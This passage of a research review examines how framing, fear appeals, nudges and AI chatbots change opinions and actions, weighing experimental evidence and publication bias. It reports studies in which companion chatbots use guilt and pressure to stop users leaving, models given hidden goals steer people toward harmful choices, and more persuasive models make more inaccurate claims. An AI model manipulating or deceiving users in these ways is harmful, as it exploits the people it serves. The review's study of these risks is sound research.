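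The result for intentions is less informative than you would expect from the sample size. Participants' average intention was 6.47 out of 7, so a better message had little room to raise it. Attitudes to policy had room to change but barely did. Everyone read the advice in one frame or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either message was better than none. Most people had also heard this advice many times by then, and Dorison and colleagues suggest that framing might matter more on new subjects, such as genetic testing, where people have not yet formed an opinion.

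Smaller studies had similar results. *Persuasiveness of Public Health Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Stanulewicz-Buckley and Cartwright, 2024) tested real UK government posters and a reworded version on 300 people. The more negative wording made people feel worse but did not measurably change their willingness to follow the guidance. The planned samples were large enough to detect an effect of 0.40 SD, so the study could easily have missed a small one. *Framing Messages to Deal With the COVID-19 Crisis* (Gantiva, Jiménez-Leal and Urriago-Rayo, 2021) asked 319 Colombians to compare messages. Participants thought that gain-framed health messages would motivate them more and that loss-framed ones conveyed the risk better, but people's guesses about what would persuade them are weak evidence of what actually does.

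Teye-Kwadjo (2022), in *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*, recommends gain framing, partly because of a 2007 meta-analysis by O'Keefe and Jensen. Across 93 studies of disease prevention with 21,656 participants, they found that gain-framed messages were more persuasive, but the advantage was tiny, with a correlation of 0.03 between framing and persuasion, or about 0.06 SD. In 2009 the same researchers reviewed messages about detecting disease and found a similarly small advantage for loss framing. These differences fit the theory that gain framing suits prevention and loss framing suits screening, but they are too small to be much use to a campaign. They are also far smaller than gambling experiments would suggest, where losses count for up to twice as much as gains.

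### Fear appeals

A fear appeal tries to frighten people by describing the harm they will suffer if they don't do what it recommends. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles with 27,372 participants in total. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 SD, which would be about 7 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25.

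Fear appeals had a larger effect when the message described the danger as severe and likely to affect the reader, and when it asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a repeated one, such as exercising. They also worked better with an efficacy statement, which assures readers that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will work. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even without such a statement. They also tested the idea, based on prospect theory, that fear should work better for screening than for prevention, and found no support for it.

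Critics of fear appeals set a stricter test. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, counted only experiments that varied the threat and the efficacy information independently and then measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour, by 0.31 SD, only when efficacy was high. According to Teye-Kwadjo, a frightened person has to believe four things before acting: the danger is serious, it could happen to them, the recommended action would help, and they can carry it out. Without the last two beliefs, people may become defensive. Teye-Kwadjo adds that real campaigns almost never meet all four conditions.

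Both sides found that fear works better when people can act on it. They disagree about frightening messages that don't offer a way to avoid the danger, and six studies are too few to settle that. Tannenbaum and colleagues' average probably overstates the effect on behaviour, because it mixes what people did with what they said, and because only 9% of the articles were unpublished. Only 71 of the 248 groups of participants in their analysis answered questions about how afraid they felt. A vivid description of a danger usually also gives information about it, so some of the effect may come from what people learned.

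A fraudster may be able to meet these conditions more easily than a health agency can. Paying a fake fine takes a minute and promises immediate relief, while quitting smoking takes months and may fail.

### Emotional contagion on Facebook

A platform can also change the mood of what people read without recommending anything. Facebook tried this on 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company hid some posts containing positive words from one group's news feeds, and some containing negative words from another's. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

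When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points. Posts averaged about 40 words, so this is one fewer positive word in every 25 posts. Hiding negative posts reduced the share of negative words by 0.07 percentage points. Both effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, and the researchers could detect them only because each group contained about 155,000 people.

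Word counts are a rough guide to feelings, since people may copy their friends' tone without sharing their mood. The researchers replied that copying could not be the whole explanation, because hiding positive posts also led people to use more negative words, though only by 0.04 points. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) reports separate evidence of contagion. Rain changed the emotional tone of people's posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it was not raining. Emotional expression seems to spread online, but neither study tested whether this changes what people believe or choose.

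Facebook had not asked the users for specific consent and relied on the data policy they accepted when they joined. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Verma, the editor-in-chief of the journal that published the experiment, wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out, a concern that applies whatever the size of the effect.

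### Nudges sent by governments

Nudges allow a better comparison between research and large-scale use, because two American "nudge units" kept records of every trial they ran. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 of these randomised trials, which involved 23 million people. One unit, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, worked with federal agencies, and the other, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, worked mainly with cities. Most of the nudges changed a letter or an email by simplifying it, adding a reminder or telling people what others do. In one trial, a letter encouraged members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan.

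DellaVigna and Linos compared these trials with 26 from academic journals. The sample sizes below come from the 2020 working-paper version of their *RCTs to Scale*.

| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trials | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect (percentage points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Increase relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |
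| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect (points) | 6.3 | 0.8 |

Small samples inflate the average published effect when journals mostly publish successes. Suppose that a nudge really raises take-up by 1.4 points, and that many teams test it in trials as small as the typical academic one. Their estimates would have a standard error of about 2.25 points, so an estimated benefit would have to be at least 4.4 points, or 1.96 standard errors above zero, to count as statistically significant. About 9% of the trials would find a significant benefit, and their average estimate would be about 5.5 points, four times the true effect. If journals published only those trials, the published effects would all be large even if every team had reported its result honestly. A trial as large as the typical government one would almost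 always detect an effect of 1.4 points, so selecting the significant results would barely change the average.

The academic trials showed signs of this selection. More than four times as many trials had results just above the threshold for statistical significance as just below it. The government records showed no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being written up and published. In the 2022 paper, they attributed about 70% of the gap between the two averages to selective publication made worse by small samples.

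Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges. Academic researchers more often dealt with people in person or redesigned the choice, while the government units mostly rewrote letters and emails. The units also faced more institutional constraints and tended to measure results over longer periods. The federal trials in which academics took part had an average effect of only 1.0 points, so a lack of academic expertise does not explain the gap.

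The size of the gap surprised many people who knew the published research. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of the government units' average effect, the median answer was 4 points, compared with an actual effect of 1.4. People who ran nudges professionally came closer, with a median of 1.95. The 1.4-point average may still understate what behavioural science can do for an agency. The units could rarely change defaults, which determine what happens when a person does nothing, and changing defaults tends to have larger effects. An agency that tests several letters can also keep the most effective one.

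### The dispute over the average nudge

Without a complete record of trials, researchers must estimate how many results are missing. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications, found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (SD), and described the publication bias as moderate. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data by combining several statistical models of how results go missing, and the average fell to 0.04 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14). It fell from 0.25 SD to zero for nudges that change the information people receive, which include rewording, and from 0.58 to 0.12 SD (interval 0.00 to 0.43) for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

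The title of the reanalysis overstates its findings, because Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied between studies and accepted that some nudges might work. Critics on the blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different interventions at all. Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation was an important issue.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the correction itself, because the models assume that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies that a great many nudges backfired and nobody published the results. The published estimates would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Replication Index calculates that, even in the corrected models, nudges that work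 in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44 SD, depending on the model.

This is a good reason not to conclude that nudges never work. It is less helpful to a campaign planner, who cannot know beforehand which nudges will succeed. Some of the largest effects are also misleading. The most extreme estimate, 3.08 SD, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions. Many customers finished the dish, so the amounts they ate varied little, and dividing by that small variation inflated the estimate. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8 SD.

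A similar pattern appears in research on climate-related behaviour, such as saving energy, recycling and driving less. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies that offered no financial incentives. Before correction, the average effect was 0.34 SD in studies with fewer than 100 people per group, 0.14 in those with 100 to 500 and 0.03 in larger ones. After correction, the overall average was zero.

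That last step depended on which models were included. When Hardaker and colleagues left out the ones that link an effect's size to its precision, the data favoured neither a zero nor a non-zero average. The effects in small studies can also really be larger, because a team can visit 80 households in person but would probably have to write to 80,000. The government trials are better evidence than any of these corrections because DellaVigna and Linos could count the failures instead of guessing their number.

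### Discounting a laboratory effect

The ratio of the two averages for nudges is about 0.16 (1.4 divided by 8.7), which suggests that a message with an effect of 10 points in an experiment would have an effect of about 1.6 points in a large population.

The same data give a different answer if the effects are compared as proportional increases (8.0% against 33.4%). The ratio is then 0.24, and the 10 points become 2.4. Selective publication inflates the average of many published studies, but it need not inflate a single large study whose researchers would have reported any result. For such a study, the comparison can leave out the 70% of the gap that selective publication explains. The academic average is then about 3.6 points, the ratio 0.39 and the discounted effect about 4 points.

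None of these ratios covers every step from a laboratory to a population. Both sets of nudge trials counted people who did something, such as enrolling or paying, so the comparison leaves out the step from stating an opinion to acting on it. It also leaves out differences in attention and in how firmly people hold their views. Even the ratio with the largest discount would have overestimated the effects of the stealth chatbot, which had about a tenth of the effect of an open conversation, and of campaign contact in general elections, where the average effect on votes was about zero. The same ratio might underestimate the effect of a new default. The replications of the disease problem need little correction for selective publication, but no nudge trial shows how their results would carry over to a real campaign.

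### When one percentage point matters

An effect of one percentage point can be valuable when each additional person matters. If a reworded letter to 10 million people raises the vaccination rate by one point, 100,000 more people get vaccinated. In a town of 5,000, the same letter would add 50. The change may be worth making in both places, because rewording a letter that an agency already sends costs almost nothing. An effect this small can also bring many more victims to a fraudster who sends millions of messages.

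A small effect changes the outcome of an election only if the result is close. Suppose that 5 million people vote, a message reaches a fifth of them, and 1% of those it reaches switch from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the 10,000 switchers change the gap by 20,000 votes, or 0.4% of all votes. The message changes the outcome only if the gap would otherwise have been smaller than that. Persuading 10,000 supporters to vote instead of staying home would change the gap by about half as much.

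The side effect that Dorison and colleagues found, a rise in anxiety, was mild for each person, but a national campaign could cause it in millions of people without making them any more likely to follow the advice.

Small effects are also hard for outsiders to prove. Researchers need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in a choice that divides people evenly. A government or a large platform can run a trial of that size, but most independent researchers can't.

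## Whether emotion and framing add to facts when an AI persuades

Public campaigns usually gain little from messages that frighten people or emphasize what they could lose. An AI system might still use such appeals to make its facts more persuasive, or to get people who already agree to act. So far, experiments suggest that facts do more than other techniques to change opinions. The evidence on changing people's actions is mixed, and few experiments have tested fear or guilt directly.

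### Eight ways to argue

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest comparison of persuasive strategies. Their three experiments, held between December 2024 and May 2025, included 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position, before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average.

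The team gave the models one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The plainest was only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others were to present facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values (moral reframing), point to what other people think, draw out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or borrow the style of parliamentary debate. The eighth described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

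Models instructed to use facts moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models given the plain instruction. No other strategy, including storytelling, beat the plain instruction by more than 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse. However, none of the eight strategies called for fear, guilt or warnings of loss. Storytelling and moral reframing can stir people's feelings, but their results are weak evidence of how well frightening messages would work.

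Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference to information density, the number of checkable claims a persuader makes. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. They estimated that information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions tested.

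This is good evidence that facts help, but weaker evidence that the number of facts drives the effect. The team randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and a model told to cite evidence may also sound more expert. Across the instructions, the correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, but the 95% interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

### Gains from training, and the cost in accuracy

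The team also tried post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from a large body of text. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. This made two freely downloadable Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

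The selected replies contained about 1.2 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, those would account for less than 0.4 of the 2.3 points. Unless the extra claims were unusually good, the method must have improved something else, perhaps the choice of arguments or their order.

The team used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but the share was lower where the AI was more persuasive. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

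The most extreme figures come from 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The AI made 22 claims in each, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

False claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When researchers told a Llama model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Stronger evidence is that conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Training a model on successful conversations made it 4.9 points more accurate without measurably changing its persuasiveness.

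### When the strategy hardly mattered

Other researchers have found smaller differences between strategies. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on the place of teachers' political views in the classroom. Participants received a general message, a message tailored to their traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

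Most of the strategies moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly the most effective. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no detectable effect on attitudes toward immigration. This fits the idea that information matters, because the interviewer offered no arguments, while the other three strategies used much the same arguments in different forms. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they may have missed smaller ones.

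In the levers study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, whereas Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation. Their chats lasted a few minutes at most and used an older model, which may explain the difference. The team did not test emotional appeals either.

Chatbots also rely mainly on reasons when nobody has asked them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations between users and five models, starting from questions posted on Reddit. Logical appeals appeared in 69% of the models' replies and framing in 34%. In popular human answers to the same posts, logical appeals appeared in 23%, and appeals to negative emotion were about 10 percentage points more common than in the models' replies. These figures measure how often each technique was used, not how well it persuaded, and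 "logical appeal" covers a lot of ordinary advice.

### Asking a model to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of instructing a model to use manipulative tactics. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. A third of the participants read cards that favoured one side of a choice. The others discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while the model secretly argued for one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive, and did not tell it to use the cues.

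The team looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, hostility towards an out-group ("othering"), doubt about the person's surroundings, doubt about their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They recorded whether people became surer of their view or switched sides. They also tested whether people would agree to a further step, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and whether they would donate, invest or spend part of a bonus.

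| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became surer | Both AI versions beat the cards | AI with cues did best, cards worst | AI without cue instructions did worse than the cards |
| Switched sides | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both AI versions beat the cards | AI with cues beat the other two |
| Agreed to a further step | Both AI versions beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
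| Committed money | No clear difference | Both AI versions beat the cards | No clear difference |

Instructions to manipulate improved some results for beliefs about finance and health, but never significantly changed what people did. The health results are hard to interpret because the cards used there, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

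Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the public policy conversations. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions were about equally effective. The cues may not work, or they may work but replace facts that would have worked as well. The comparison is also imperfect because the model used some cues without being instructed to. If cues were spread randomly over replies, about 37% of people who received five replies from the model without cue instructions would have seen at least one, compared with 84% of those in the other group.

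The team then compared conversations with and without each cue. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those with othering or doubt about a person's surroundings. No cue was significantly related to what people did.

These correlations do not show that fear backfires or that othering works, because the model chose its cues as the conversation went along. It may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Suppose that guilt has no effect on anyone, and that half of 100 open-minded participants and a tenth of 100 stubborn ones will change their minds. If the model uses guilt on 10 of the open-minded people and 40 of the stubborn ones, 18% of those 50 people will change their minds, compared with 34% of the rest. Guilt would seem to make persuasion less likely, but the difference would arise only because the model used it mostly on stubborn people.

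Differences between topics and countries could mislead in the same way. Othering fits more easily into some policy debates than others, and people may change their minds more readily in those debates anyway. To measure the effect of a cue, researchers would have to randomly assign which conversations contain it.

On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely than participants from other countries to agree to a further step or commit money, but less likely to become surer of their view. This could reflect differences in how people in each country answer surveys, but it is still a reason to measure actions separately from beliefs.

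### Signing petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured opinions and actions in the same conversations. In two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

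The second experiment compared eight strategies. One aroused empathy and outrage with vivid images of injustice. Another asked people to imagine how they would feel later if they had done nothing, which is close to a loss-framed appeal.

| Strategy | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All the strategies combined, with the model choosing | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 |
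| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Emotion, anticipated regret, appeals to identity, and facts about what signing achieves | about 19 on average |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The figure of 19 follows from the overall average, and each of the four strategies in that row fell between 16.2 and 20.6. Facts about the issue were therefore the worst way to get signatures, although they were among the best ways to change opinions. They still had about two-thirds of the effect of the combined strategy. The emotional appeals beat them by 4.4 points at most and did no better than asking people to make a plan, which needs no emotion.

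Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. The coefficient was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. They warn that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. But with so few conditions, these estimates are very imprecise. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.6 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

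Participants' reports of how much they learned are better evidence. In both experiments, conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on opinions (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

The AI also changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and raised signing mostly among those who did. Supporters have less need for another argument, but they may not have signed yet. Facts could therefore seem to do little to prompt action because the people most likely to act had already accepted them.

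The conversations also raised donations a little. In the first experiment, people who had been persuaded to sign gave the organisation behind the petition an average of 8 pence more than the control group, out of bonuses of between £0.50 and £4. But signing a petition takes little effort, and giving away part of a small bonus costs little. Neither result shows what would persuade someone to get vaccinated or change their diet.

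### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six apps. It exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app.

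On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, so the rate for all 1,200 goodbyes was 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too early, and the second was to imply that the chatbot would suffer if the user left.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. The chatbot's reply was either neutral or used one of the tactics, chosen at random. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

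| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 3.60 | 98 |
| Language of physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claim that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The largest effect, which the paper's abstract describes as an increase of up to 14 times, was only about three messages and 82 seconds. The most effective tactic worked by making people curious about what the chatbot had left to say. Anger also explained some of the extra messages for all five tactics. Guilt explained none of them, and the reply most clearly designed to cause guilt, a claim that the chatbot needed the user, had the smallest effect.

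The experiment probably overstates how well the tactics kept people talking against their will. When De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations, they found that about 75% of the participants had repeated that they were leaving and 43% were being polite. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, whereas the others invited an answer, so a friendly question with no emotional pressure might have kept people nearly as long.

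Guilt could be stronger in a real relationship than after 15 minutes with a stranger. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Some companions claimed to need care or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study shows that such messages occur, but with 16 volunteers and no comparison group, it cannot show how common they are or whether they keep people from leaving.

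Some of these tactics may drive users away later. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 other people one of the replies and asked them to rate their intention to stop using the app from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the claim that the chatbot needed the user and 74 after the language of restraint. The hint about missing something had kept people longest, but the average after it was 43, which was not detectably higher than after the neutral reply.

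### An experiment that could settle the question

There is good evidence that facts change opinions better than the alternatives researchers have tried, but little evidence that emotion gets people to act. Plans and small commitments produced at least as many signatures as emotional appeals did, and curiosity kept people in a chat longer than guilt did. Whether people act may depend less on emotion than on whether they already agree and how clear and easy the next step is.

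A better test would vary facts and emotion independently. Researchers could randomly assign people to conversations with many facts or few, and with or without an appeal to fear or guilt, while keeping the length and the request the same. They would recruit supporters and opponents of a cause, and measure everyone's opinions and actions. Some of the actions should require time, effort or money, and some should come a week later, when the feeling has faded.

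If about half of the participants would sign a petition anyway, a study would need roughly 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point effect of emotion. It would need about 35,000, less than half the number in the levers study, to test whether that effect is three points larger when the message includes facts than when it doesn't.

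## Whether AI can find and exploit the wordings that bias choices

In most of these experiments, people wrote the persuasive tactics and told a model to use them. An AI system might instead learn on its own what changes people's choices, either from records of earlier choices or by working towards a hidden goal set by its operator. A system can also change how something is framed without anyone intending it, for example when it shortens a product review.

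### Learning from people's choices

Before the current chatbots existed, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that a machine can learn to exploit regularities in human choices. The researchers first trained a small neural network on records of people playing a simple game, until it could predict a player's next choice from that player's earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to play against this imitation player. The adversary controlled what the imitation player saw or won, and was rewarded whenever the player did what the researchers wanted. Training took far more games than real people could have played, so the researchers needed the imitation player. Finally, they tested the adversary on new human players.

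In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which could hide a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so neither was better overall. Even so, 157 people chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had treated the squares alike. Simulations showed that the adversary placed rewards behind the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square.

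In the second game, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 rounds by changing only when the rare symbols appeared. In the third, a person could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first and then sharply cut its repayments, and it earned more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to be fair, narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

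None of these games involved wording, so they do not show that a machine can discover new framing effects. The method also depends on having the right data. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the imitation human to choose the target square 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on human data.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) came closer to framing by changing how an AI system explained its advice. In one of the four tasks, participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The system gave a recommendation and showed how much each fact about the defendant had counted for or against it. Li and Yin trained a model on the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task, and it predicted 65% to 79% of such decisions. They then used the model to search for the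 explanation most likely to produce a decision they had picked in advance. The recommendation stayed the same, and the altered explanation still had to support it.

In the harmful version of the defendant task, Li and Yin altered the explanations to push people toward predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair in three of the four tasks, on at least one of two measures. In a benign version, Li and Yin used the same method to make decisions more accurate, and it worked in the same three tasks. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones. These ratings don't show that people can't spot the manipulation, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with.

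Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that explanations matched to each user's own criteria can steer decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible.

The systems in the 2020 and 2024 experiments needed records of people doing the same task, and neither wrote any text. A language model has learned from a huge amount of writing in which people persuade, advise and sell to one another, so its operator may be able to give it a goal without first collecting such records.

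### Giving an AI a hidden goal

An experiment approved by the University of Hong Kong tested this on 233 people. Each participant read about everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, and rated four solutions from 1 to 10. One solution suited the situation best and the other three were harmful in some way. One fitness tracker, for instance, had a low price but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants then discussed the problem with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the solutions again.

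The researchers gave one version of the model neutral instructions to help the user. They gave a second version the hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option. A third version had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics. All three versions received the participant's scores on a short personality test.

In the financial problems, participants' odds of rating the promoted option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the second version as with the neutral one, and 8.0 times as high with the third. In the emotional problems, the ratios were 5.5 and 5.7. Odds ratios sound larger than differences in percentages, but the effect would still be large if 20% of the neutral group had preferred the harmful option, since an odds ratio of 5.2 would then mean that about 57% of the manipulated group did.

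Giving the model a list of tactics made no clear difference overall. Similarly, in DeepMind's finance task, instructions to use manipulative cues did not change what people did with their money. The model may have been able to use the tactics without the list, or the tactics may matter less than having a trusted adviser who works against the user. Either way, an operator would not need expertise in psychology to manipulate people with such a model.

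The participants had little reason to resist. The problems were hypothetical, the products had no brand names, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. They were also answering for an imagined user, whose needs they may not have cared about.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) removed one of these weaknesses by paying people more when they chose well. Participants set up a savings plan and picked one of two fictional funds that tracked the same share index. Each fund was cheaper on one of two fees, so the choice looked like a trade-off, but for any given contribution one fund cost less in total.

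*How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (University of Bayreuth, 2026) describes a study of 3,700 people in which about 64% chose the better fund without advice. The share rose to about 87% when a chatbot recommended the better fund and fell to about 34% when it recommended the worse one. Paid human advisers had smaller effects in the same directions. Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank, and that the bank could profit from their choice, did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence.

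The advice affected people differently depending on their skill. Among those who invested small amounts, only 28% chose the better fund on their own. This is worse than chance, so something about the fees was probably misleading them. Good advice from a chatbot raised the share to more than 74%. People who invested larger amounts tended to know more about finance, and more than 87% of them chose correctly without help, but fewer than half did when given a misleading AI recommendation.

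This is better evidence than the fitness tracker example, because participants lost money by following bad advice and could have caught the error with some arithmetic. But it is evidence about trust in a recommendation rather than the effect of clever wording. The experiment did not compare a chatbot that searched for the most effective way to describe the fees with one that confidently named the wrong fund, which might have worked as well.

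In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who used a model with a partisan bias became more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched that bias, even when it went against their own party. People who knew more about AI tended to be less affected, but the correlation was weak.

### Frames that change when nobody asks

A summary has to leave things out, and choosing what to leave out is a form of emphasis framing. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this changes the tone of a text. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then labelled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral.

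The labels differed in 21.86% of cases, averaged over the four models and both kinds of text. For individual models, the rate ranged from 14.5% to 34.5% on reviews and from 21.9% to 26.2% on interviews. In about 6% of cases, the summary also resembled the opening third of the text noticeably more than the middle third, which could hide a complaint that comes after initial praise.

Most of the changes were mild. The framing of interviews mainly shifted between negative and neutral, in both directions, and the most common change to a review was from positive to neutral. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. Three of the four models made reviews more favourable about as often as less favourable, while the fourth mostly toned down praise. The labelling model can also make mistakes, which can look like changes of frame.

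The four models were GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama models and Phi-3-mini, all far behind current systems. The study did not test whether the summaries affected anyone. A later version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), covered more models, including Gemma-3-27B, and added a test with readers. It found that sentiment changed in 26.42% of cases.

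In one test, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes customers as 32% more likely to buy after reading summaries, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or an increase of about 62%.

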